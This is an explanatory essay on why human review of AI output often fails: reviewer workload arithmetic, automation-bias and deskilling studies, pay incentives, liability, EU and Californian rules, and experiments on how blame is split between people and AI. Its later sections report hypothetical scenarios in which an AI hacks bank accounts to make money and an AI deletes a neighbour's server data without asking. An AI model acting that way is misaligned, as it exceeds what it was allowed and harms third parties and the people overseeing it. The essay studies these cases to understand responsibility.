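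It is hard to know which side of the threshold a system is on. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts properly and find no errors. Suppose more than 8.5% of drafts are faulty, but the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of what it is. In Lijo's model, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the work as a whole takes 33.5 minutes longer once someone has dealt with the extra errors. That person is often in another department or company, so the reviewer's own figures look good.

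Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which checked briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. The reviewers let no wrong figures through when their instructions gave the true error rate. When the instructions gave a rate ten times too low, they checked seven fewer figures per brief and approved a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment shows how a false belief about accuracy can produce bad review without fatigue, though it is not evidence about people.

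### Fluent and well-referenced mistakes

AI systems can attach references to a false statement as easily as to a true one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that references, like fluent writing, can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show the effect of references most clearly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. The system raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

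The harm was concentrated in cases where the doctor had the right answer and the system had a wrong one. In these cases, doctors kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought that none of the sources supported the system, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the doctors may have found support more readily on questions where they were already unsure. Even so, the doctors checked the sources, as careful reviewers should, and the sources misled them.

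Among Fan and Chang's students, satisfaction with the work had almost no relationship with how many planted errors they caught (a correlation of 0.015). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent output makes automation bias worse than it was with older software, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

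### Not knowing how the output was made

A statement is easier to check when the reviewer knows where it came from. Naito contrasts AI text with a thermometer reading, which everybody knows is a temperature and can compare with another thermometer. A reviewer of AI text first has to work out whether a passage is a factual claim, an inference or an opinion, because each could be wrong in a different way. When the author is known, the reviewer can often tell which it is from the source. Naito expects uncertainty about a text's origin to slow this sorting, though nobody has measured by how much.

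Reviewers can miss errors even when they can see what the system did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, in this case by operating a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. For someone who must answer for the result, becoming more confident without becoming more accurate may be worse than no improvement.

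Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the output. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 code reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time each took. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 6.0 for changes written by people to 4.9 for changes written by AI. These rankings are self-reported and do not show that reviewers catch more errors. Reviewers of a letter or a case summary have no equivalent test, so they have to go back to the original records, especially to notice something the AI left out. In the study by Biro and colleagues, doctors missed omissions about as often as outright errors.

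### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence for Bainbridge's warning about lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

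The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors do the job alone, which is probably related to how well they check a machine but not quite the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An organisation whose junior staff only approve AI output may eventually run out of people with the experience to notice its errors.

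Reviewing does not have to erode skill. Fan and Chang had earlier assigned their students to different ways of writing four reports, then had them all write another without AI. Students who had judged and revised AI text for the first four wrote better final reports than those who had never used AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. The benefit was weaker among students who tended to depend on AI, and according to the logs, they more often asked the AI to do the evaluation for them. Reviewers seem to keep their skill if they do the evaluation themselves, which again takes time.

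### When volume outgrows the reviewers

All these problems get worse as the number of items grows. Naito reduces the question of time to one condition. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time a proper review of one output takes, and C the total time that reviewers have. Proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

If V × L is larger than C, some items go unread or each gets less time than it needs.

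Suppose an office receives 400 AI drafts a day, of which 3%, or 12, contain an error, and that a proper check takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking every draft properly would take 2,400 minutes, but the office's one reviewer has 420 minutes a day, enough for 70 drafts. If the reviewer looks at all 400 anyway, each gets 63 seconds. If a check this short catches 20% of errors, an average of 9.6 errors pass each day with the reviewer's approval.

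| Arrangement | Errors in the drafts | Time per draft checked | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers check all 400 drafts properly | 12 | 6 minutes | 2.4 |
| One reviewer checks 70 and leaves 330 unread | 12 | 6 minutes | 10.3 |
| One reviewer checks all 400 | 12 | 63 seconds | 9.6 |
| One reviewer checks 1,200 drafts from a system with half the error rate | 18 | 21 seconds | 14.4, if the reviewer still catches 20% |

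The last row shows a better AI system. If its error rate halves but the office triples its output, there are 18 errors a day instead of 12, and the reviewer has 21 seconds for each draft. The reviewer would probably catch fewer than 20% of the errors at that speed, so 14.4 missed errors a day is an optimistic figure.

The office may not notice the missed errors. When one reviewer checks 400 drafts a day and finds 2.4 errors, the system's error rate looks like 0.6% instead of 3%. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. A manager who reads the review log could reasonably conclude that the system is accurate enough to produce more drafts.

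If the volume of work compounds, hiring more reviewers only delays the point at which the work exceeds their time. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years. An office that went from six reviewers to twelve would need twenty-four to gain the next 2.6 years, so each extension requires twice as many new staff as the last. Reviewers can keep up permanently only if their number grows as fast as the work. Faster checking also only delays that point, although the delay can be long. Naito calculates that a permanent 95% cut in the reviewing load would add 11.4 years at the same growth rate, which many managers would consider a solution.

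Naito calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis". Nobody has measured L and C for a real institution and shown when its error rate starts to rise, and the paper's growth rates are assumptions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but an office cannot use it to work out how many drafts are too many.

Recent evidence suggests that AI work still needs a lot of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of the final results reliable, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could therefore badly misjudge how much review it would need.

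Checking also takes up much of the time that AI saves on office work. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo's paper of October 2026 reports that when an expert reviews every output from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and redoes the failures, the work goes only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster than without AI. Even if GPT-5 made no mistakes, review time would limit the gain to 3.6 times. Newer models need less redoing, but they cannot raise that limit unless the review also gets shorter, so an employer who expects anything near a hundredfold gain is in effect expecting the reviewer not to read the work.

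The growth in volume is easiest to see where outsiders can submit as much as they like. Naito cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Reviewers are already letting obvious errors through. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computing conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

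Naito's argument is meant for institutions like patent offices, which cannot easily control how many applications they receive. Most employers, however, decide how much AI output to generate. If the office in the example produced 70 drafts a day, its one reviewer could check them all properly.

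## Why do organisations keep a reviewer who cannot really review?

An organisation whose reviewer cannot keep up with 400 AI drafts a day could produce fewer drafts or hire more reviewers. It may do neither, because an overstretched reviewer is still useful. The reviewer costs little, helps the organisation comply with rules that require a human, gives it someone to name when something goes wrong, and does the checking that AI vendors leave to their customers. An organisation can have all these reasons without anyone wanting a scapegoat.

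### Saving on labour

Employers save more when they need fewer people to oversee their AI, and consultants promote AI on that basis. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* suggests that one manager with a small human team "could orchestrate hundreds of agents", and also calls for "accountable human oversight". In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) makes an informed guess that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". If that is roughly right, much of the saving McKinsey describes would come from agents that nobody is really watching.

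AI can also make careful work more expensive to buy, even while it makes the work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can either take care, which always produces good output, or do the minimum, which produces it with probability q. The firm sees the output but not the effort, so it pays a wage w only for good output. If care costs the worker H and the minimum costs L, the worker takes care only when w − H is at least qw − L, which means that

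w ≥ (H − L) / (1 − q).

The model assumes that AI reduces L by more than H, since a chatbot makes a passable draft much easier to produce but helps less with making sure it is right. This widens the gap between H and L, which raises the wage needed for careful work.

Suppose good output is worth 80 to the firm, and minimal work produces it 80% of the time. For the worker, the effort of careful work is equivalent to losing 10, and that of minimal work to losing 6. The worker has no better offer elsewhere. The firm must pay 20 to get careful work, and it does so because this leaves it 60, while minimal work would leave it 58. AI then reduces the effort to 9 for careful work and 3 for minimal work. Careful work now requires a wage of 30 and leaves the firm 50, while minimal work leaves it 61. The firm switches to minimal work and is 1 better off than before AI. The worker loses 10, the amount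 by which the old wage exceeded the effort, and a fifth of the output is now bad.

Fahn and colleagues call the two kinds of work good jobs and bad jobs. A bad job isn't necessarily an accountability sink, because the firm might openly accept lower quality. It becomes one if the firm stops paying for care but still holds the worker responsible for quality. Their model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often employers do this.

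### Why vigilance gets more expensive

In 2025, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified a related problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can't easily see whether a reviewer is paying attention, so it rewards correct results. But when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread gets nearly the same rewards as one who reads it all. As the AI improves, the employer must offer a larger reward to make reading worthwhile.

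In a simplified version, checking one item costs the reviewer effort c, the AI makes errors at rate p, and checking catches a share d of them. Checking therefore changes the result for only p × d of the items. A reward R for getting the result right makes checking worthwhile only if

R ≥ c / (pd).

With c = 1 and d = 0.8, the reward must be at least 12.5 when 10% of items contain errors, and at least 125 when 1% do.

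The cost to the employer depends on what it can observe. If it can identify catches and pay only for those, the reward per catch is ten times higher at the lower error rate, but catches are ten times rarer, so the average cost stays at 1 per item. The paradox arises when the employer sees only whether the final item is correct. It then pays the reward for nearly every item, including all those the AI got right by itself, so the average cost per item is about 12 at the higher error rate and almost 125 at the lower one.

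*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that the problem extends well beyond this example. If workers are indifferent to risk and receive a fixed amount for each correct item, either across all their work or only in a random spot check, their average pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, may slow the growth. But if pay depends only on whether results are correct, the amount needed for real effort still rises without limit as errors disappear.

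They also found that employers can avoid the paradox by planting errors. If an employer adds a known error to 5% of items, a bonus of 25 for each one caught is enough in the simplified version, however accurate the AI is. The average cost is again 1 per item, as long as reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. The paradox therefore shows that ordinary performance pay is a poor way to encourage vigilance, but it does not show that vigilance is unaffordable.

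Better incentives can still use up some of the time that AI saves. In the experiments reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement should matter most improved the joint results of people and AI. They also increased mental load, and participants completed fewer tasks.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm facing the paradox might delay using advanced AI, use it without reviewers, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A firm could also keep the reviewer and replace the reward with a threat of dismissal. Yin and colleagues leave this option out, since their model has no fines, but it is tempting because the threat costs an employer nothing until it dismisses someone.

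The same arithmetic suggests when a threat could work. Suppose a check takes six minutes, 1% of items contain errors and the employer traces one missed error in ten. To make checking worthwhile for the reviewer, the penalty must be equivalent to at least 1,250 checks, or 125 hours of work. Most people would lose more than that if they lost their job, so the threat could make a reviewer careful. At an error rate of 0.1%, the figure rises to 1,250 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, and the threat starts to look weak. Both figures assume that the reviewer has six minutes for each item. Someone with 63 seconds per draft cannot do the check whatever the penalty, so the threat adds to their worry without making the work much safer.

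### When someone else bears the harm

Employers have less reason to pay for checking when other people suffer most of the harm from errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating tasks to keep falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the results falls much more slowly, because verification takes human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that people cannot afford to check. Using that work unchecked becomes "privately rational" when a firm keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu want liability rules that make firms bear more of that risk.

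The office with 400 drafts a day has one reviewer, who lets 9.6 errors through each day. Six reviewers would let through 2.4. If each reviewer costs $80,000 a year, hiring five more would cost $400,000 and catch 7.2 more errors a day, or 1,800 over 250 working days, at about $222 each. If an average error does $500 of harm, the new reviewers would prevent $900,000 of harm a year, more than twice what they cost.

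The firm, however, compares the $222 with its own share of the $500. It gains from hiring all five only if it bears more than about 44% of the harm. If it bears 30%, the new reviewers save it $270,000 and cost it $400,000, so it does not hire them, and its customers and others suffer the remaining harm.

The required share rises as the AI improves, because the same five salaries buy fewer catches.

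| Share of drafts with an error | Extra errors caught a year | Cost of each extra catch | Share of the harm the firm must bear before it hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,800 | $222 | 44% |
| 2% | 1,200 | $333 | 67% |
| 1.5% | 900 | $444 | 89% |
| 1% | 600 | $667 | Hiring costs more than the harm it prevents |

In the last row, even a firm that bore all the harm would be right not to hire the five. Thin checking can be sensible when errors are rare and do little damage, but it is then unfair to punish the reviewer for errors the firm decided to let through.

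The calculation also gives an innocent reason for keeping the first reviewer. At 63 seconds a draft, that person still catches 2.4 of the 12 daily errors, or 600 a year, at a cost of about $133 each. A firm that bears between 27% and 44% of the harm would therefore keep one hurried reviewer and not hire five more, just to reduce its losses. If it bears less than 27%, the reviewer costs the firm more than the caught errors would have, so it must have some other reason for keeping the job. These percentages depend on the assumed figures, especially the guess that a hurried check catches 20% of errors, and a real firm could also hire one or two people instead of five.

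Catalini and colleagues expect people who take on liability for AI output to be paid well, because few will be willing to do it. An employee who serves as an accountability sink gives the organisation similar protection without being paid extra for it. Unlike an insurer, an employee whose job has gradually turned into approving AI output may have had no chance to inspect the risk, set a price or refuse to take it on.

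### Rules that demand a human

Some laws require a person to take part in certain automated decisions, which gives organisations another reason to keep a reviewer. How much protection this offers depends on whether the law requires the reviewer to be capable or only to be present. European and Californian rules now lean towards requiring capability, but none of those discussed here specifies how long a review must take.

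Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that other laws authorise. The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to include a human reviewer, even a token one, so that they can argue that the article does not apply. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, however, a token reviewer is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

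The EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied the score while the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

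After SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even if there is a person at the end of the process. The court did not say how closely someone has to follow a score before their own part stops counting, and its ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another. But an employer whose reviewers approve nearly everything would find it harder to argue that the reviewers make the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of Uber in April 2023. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it closed over suspected fraud, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic.

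The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, though only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

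The AI Act requires a capable reviewer but does not mention time. In *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026) calls it "accountability theater" to rely on a reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer, a list very like the one in Article 26. A careless inspector might accept a trained reviewer who has formal authority and ten seconds per case, though a stricter one could say that this reviewer lacks the necessary support. Employers also have longer to prepare, because an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

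California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Nobody could do this at the pace reported for Cigna's doctors. However, SB 1120 sets no maximum caseload, so a regulator would need to obtain working records to show that a signed review never really happened.

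Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, argues that AI rules scrutinise algorithms heavily while blindly trusting the humans in the loop. This is too harsh on laws that require reviewers to have competence and authority, but he is right that the rules treat humans and algorithms differently. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must declare its accuracy, but nobody has to measure what share of its errors the human overseer catches. An organisation can therefore prove that it has a reviewer much more easily than a regulator can prove that the reviewer is ineffective, which makes a nominal reviewer attractive even under a law that forbids one.

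### Vendor terms

AI vendors' contracts also make checking the customer's job. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, which apply to individual users, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". The terms require human review only "as appropriate", so the user decides whether a person is needed. In the version for American users, OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months.

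Anthropic's usage policy from September 2025 is stricter about certain high-risk services for consumers, including legal, medical and insurance advice. For these, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before anyone finalises it or passes it on. The policy does not specify how long the professional should spend on the review. Both vendors have a good reason for such clauses, because they do not know what a customer will do with the output and could not check it themselves.

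Vendors recognise the strain this puts on customers. Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (2026), he writes, "Execution shifts to the system. Responsibility still sits with the human." He regards this mismatch as one of the biggest obstacles to selling AI to large organisations.

When a business accepts vendor terms that require it to check the AI's output, it usually passes that duty to its staff through a workplace policy. Both instructions are reasonable, but neither the vendor nor the manager who copies the clause into the policy has to find out whether the employee has time to follow it. Vendor terms therefore help explain how the duty reaches a reviewer. They give the employer little reason to keep the review superficial, because the employer bears the loss from a bad output whether or not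 the review was thorough.

### A name to give

When an AI system causes harm, regulators, journalists and customers want to know who was responsible, and a named reviewer gives the organisation an answer. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published 29 AI experts' views on the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

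Most of the panel worried that organisations would blame the software. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, warned that the more people speak as if agents decide things, the easier it becomes for firms and governments to "launder responsibility". Among the dissenters, Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University thought governance could treat agents as autonomous without failing. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management objected to treating them as autonomous for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

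One of the article's recommendations from the discussion was "Name a human accountable for every decision". It argued that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept an AI agent in that role. The 72% figure comes from the published vote on the statement about autonomy, so it does not measure support for naming someone. The article also recommended that the developers, the company using the system and the people who set its task share responsibility.

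SmarterArticles points out that the two recommendations are in tension, because naming a person is much easier than setting up a working arrangement for sharing responsibility. A company in a hurry could do the first and neglect the second. Naming a human is good advice if the company names someone who can change the system, such as the executive who decides how many drafts it produces and how many people check them. If the company instead names a reviewer who lacks that power, its governance documents describe an accountability sink.

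A visible human can also make people more willing to use an algorithm, even if the human makes the decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which 292 students at the Swiss university ETH predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, with the option of help from a statistical model or from other people's estimates. About two thirds chose the model when they had to accept its answer, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate on average, and they were less likely to step in when the advice was at its worst. These students were reassured by their own power to intervene. Customers may not be as reassured by a stranger's power to do so, but a company that wants people to accept its AI has some reason to think a human in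 the loop will help.

### What blaming an employee achieves

Blaming an employee usually doesn't spare the employer from paying. Employers are generally vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so a customer harmed by a faulty letter can sue the company no matter who approved it. The employee is also unlikely to have enough money to be worth suing. In the office with 400 drafts, dismissing the reviewer would not reduce how much of the harm the firm pays for. That depends mostly on whether the people affected notice the errors, can trace them to the firm, and have a legal claim worth bringing.

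This limits how much the desire to escape liability can explain. Blaming an employee mainly protects the company's reputation, its managers and its product. If one person failed to follow the policy, customers can keep trusting the software, and nobody needs to ask who set the workload. Managers may benefit even when the company does not, because the company pays the damages while they keep their jobs. A company can shift more of the cost when the reviewer is a freelancer, since businesses are usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors, though they may still be liable for their own carelessness.

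The protection is also fragile, because a blamed employee has a strong reason to describe the conditions they worked under. Jeffrey Stephan's testimony shows how much that can damage an employer.

### Design or drift

Some organisations have deliberately created jobs for people to take the blame, as German newspapers did when they appointed sitting editors. Evidence that organisations have done this with AI is hard to find. The published accounts of the summer reading list contain none, and the families suing UnitedHealth do not allege that it kept reviewers in order to blame them.

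Review can become inadequate without anyone planning it, because an office's output can grow a little each month while nobody reconsiders the reviewer's hours. O'Reilly describes the same decline in automated systems, where sending uncertain decisions to a person is defensible when they are infrequent but fails at hundreds of decisions an hour.

Organisations are more likely to drift into token review when the people who choose the system do not have to supervise it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who introduces an algorithm to meet an organisation's goals, from a practical decision-maker, who oversees its recommendations. The strategic decision-maker sees the rising output and the savings, while the practical decision-maker sees the growing queue and may be reluctant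 to admit to not reading everything in it.

The available evidence suggests that drift and ordinary cost-cutting probably create more of these jobs than deliberate scapegoating does. But an employer can usually calculate in an afternoon how long reviewers spend on each item, because most review software records when each item was opened and approved. A manager who sees that figure, or hears from a reviewer that the work is impossible, and still changes neither the volume nor the staffing has chosen to keep a nominal reviewer, whatever the original intention was.

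## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI fail together?

People tend to hold the human more responsible when they cannot tell whether the human or the AI made the mistake. When the AI clearly chose the harmful act by itself, they blame the AI more. They seem to blame an individual user or employee less when they can also blame a company. This evidence comes from people judging invented cases. None of the cases involved a reviewer with 63 seconds per draft, although some came fairly close.

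### A mistake in a bank's lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant imagined a bank employee who assessed loan applications with a teammate, either another employee or an AI system. Participants then learned that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as setting loan limits according to applicants' backgrounds, but had not identified which member made it.

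Participants divided the responsibility between the two teammates on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an equal split.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
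| 3 | 296 | Loans that customers could not afford | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one. It made no significant difference whether the mistake had caused customers financial hardship or only extra work for another team. People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to Jo, but they still took more when they imagined working with an AI than with a human.

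People assign an AI less responsibility than they would a human colleague, but not always less than the person working with it. In the first study, participants who imagined an AI teammate still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility. In the second study, answers also varied roughly twice as much for a human and an AI as for two humans, where they stayed close to an equal split.

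### Perceived autonomy

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to have been to act differently. Because an AI works within instructions and limits that other people set, it seems to be carrying out a task, while the employee seems to have been free to question or overrule the result.

To test this, participants in the second study also rated which teammate had more freedom, independence and say in how to do the work. The human scored about 70 out of 100 alongside an AI and about 53 alongside another employee. In the study's statistical model, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that an AI teammate added to the human's responsibility. The researchers also tested whether people took more responsibility because AI threatened their sense of worth, or because they thought an AI had less of a mind. Participants did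 think the AI had less of a mind, but neither idea explained the result.

Observers assume the autonomy in this explanation. The scenarios did not say how many applications the employee handled in a day or whether the bank would have tolerated frequent disagreement with the AI, so participants filled in those details. On average, they assumed that the human had more freedom. This assumption would hurt an employee who was a reviewer in name only.

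The evidence that perceived autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their first answer. The researchers also never varied how much freedom the employee had. They did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance (preregistration), but they have made the data public. The first study's result was barely statistically significant, while those of the other three were much clearer.

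The employee ends up with more of the blame than the AI, but whether this is a mistake is debatable. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an equal split as the correct answer because nothing in the scenarios incriminated either teammate. However, one question in the second study asked who should take most of the punishment, and nobody can punish software. Someone who thinks only people can be responsible might reasonably give the employee more than 50 without believing the employee had done anything worse.

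The study also let participants blame only the employee or the AI, not the bank that had paired the two.

### When the AI chose the harmful act

People judge an AI much more harshly when they know that it made the decision itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. The average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

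In a second study, with about 160 people, blame depended mostly on who had decided to break into the accounts. The result reversed when the user had ordered the hack, with the user receiving 87 and the AI 47. Having the AI choose the goal as well as the method made almost no difference compared with having it choose the method alone.

A third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Together, the second and third studies show how much blame humans and AIs received for the same act.

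| Who hacked the accounts | Blame when ordered to hack | Blame when told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| An AI, instructed by a human | 47 | 74 |
| A human, instructed by an AI | 87 | 94 |

Participants largely excused an AI that followed a human's order, but hardly excused a human who followed an AI's. Carro and Lagnado think the likely reason is again autonomy, since people expect a human to be able to refuse. This suggests that employees who have to act on an AI's recommendations may still be blamed for the results. But breaking into a bank is an obvious crime, and people may be more forgiving of someone who followed a plausible recommendation that turned out to be wrong.

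The innocent user is a poor model of a reviewer because that user never saw the AI's plan and could not approve or reject it. The low blame rating suggests that people are fairly lenient towards someone who gives an AI a harmless task, but it does not show that they would be as lenient towards someone who signed the result.

### When the AI errs and the human misses it

An error that gets past a reviewer usually involves two failures, one by the AI and one by the person who should have caught it. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this combination in cars, describing fatal accidents in which two drivers shared control. One drove and the other could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine.

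When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less than the human. For example, a car might head for a pedestrian while its human supervisor fails to step in. The supervisor is much like a reviewer who approves a bad draft, except that a reviewer may have hundreds of drafts to check.

Carro and Lagnado cite two later studies of autonomous vehicles, from 2021 and 2025, in which people instead blamed the systems more than the humans. People may therefore blame a human supervisor more than a machine that also failed, as they did in the 2020 study, but they don't always do so.

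Mock-jury research on radiologists distinguishes between ignoring a correct AI and agreeing with a wrong one. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 American adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. That situation is nearly the opposite of an accountability sink, because the AI was right and the radiologist had the warning and the power to act on it.

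When the software had also missed the abnormality, which is closer to a nominal reviewer's position, participants sided with the patient about as often as they did when no AI was involved. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the software was wrong. Together these results give a cautious radiologist a reason to follow every alert, including doubtful ones, because disagreeing with the software increases the legal risk and agreeing with it does little to reduce it.

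### Where the blame goes when an AI cannot bear it

In a real lawsuit, the jury cannot assign fault to an AI, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise place on the AI. In their preregistered experiment, 199 American adults served as mock jurors, and each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI.

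In one case, an author emails his unpublished novel to a few friends for comments. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system instead of reading it. The company behind the system trains it on users' uploads, other users extract long passages, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. In another case, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's shop. The AI deletes the neighbour's data to make space. In the remaining cases, a scammer uses a cloned voice, and a man with kidney trouble follows a diet plan.

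The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that made the AI, and the AI itself. Among the 190 who passed the attention checks on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors blamed the AI at least partly in nearly 40% of allocations in the cases about the novel and the deleted data, but less often in the other two cases, where the AI company's product had not caused the harm.

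The jurors' reasons varied. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first, while another thought that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who believed that everyday AI systems can plan or have feelings were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. This fits the bank studies' finding that beliefs about an AI's mind explain little.

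Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the whole amount among the other three. The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the user or the victim rather than the company. Three jurors who started from identical figures in the case of the novel show why the amount of leakage depends on how it is measured.

| Fault, in % | Victim | Company | User | AI |
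|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation by all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's second allocation | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror's second allocation | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror's second allocation | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

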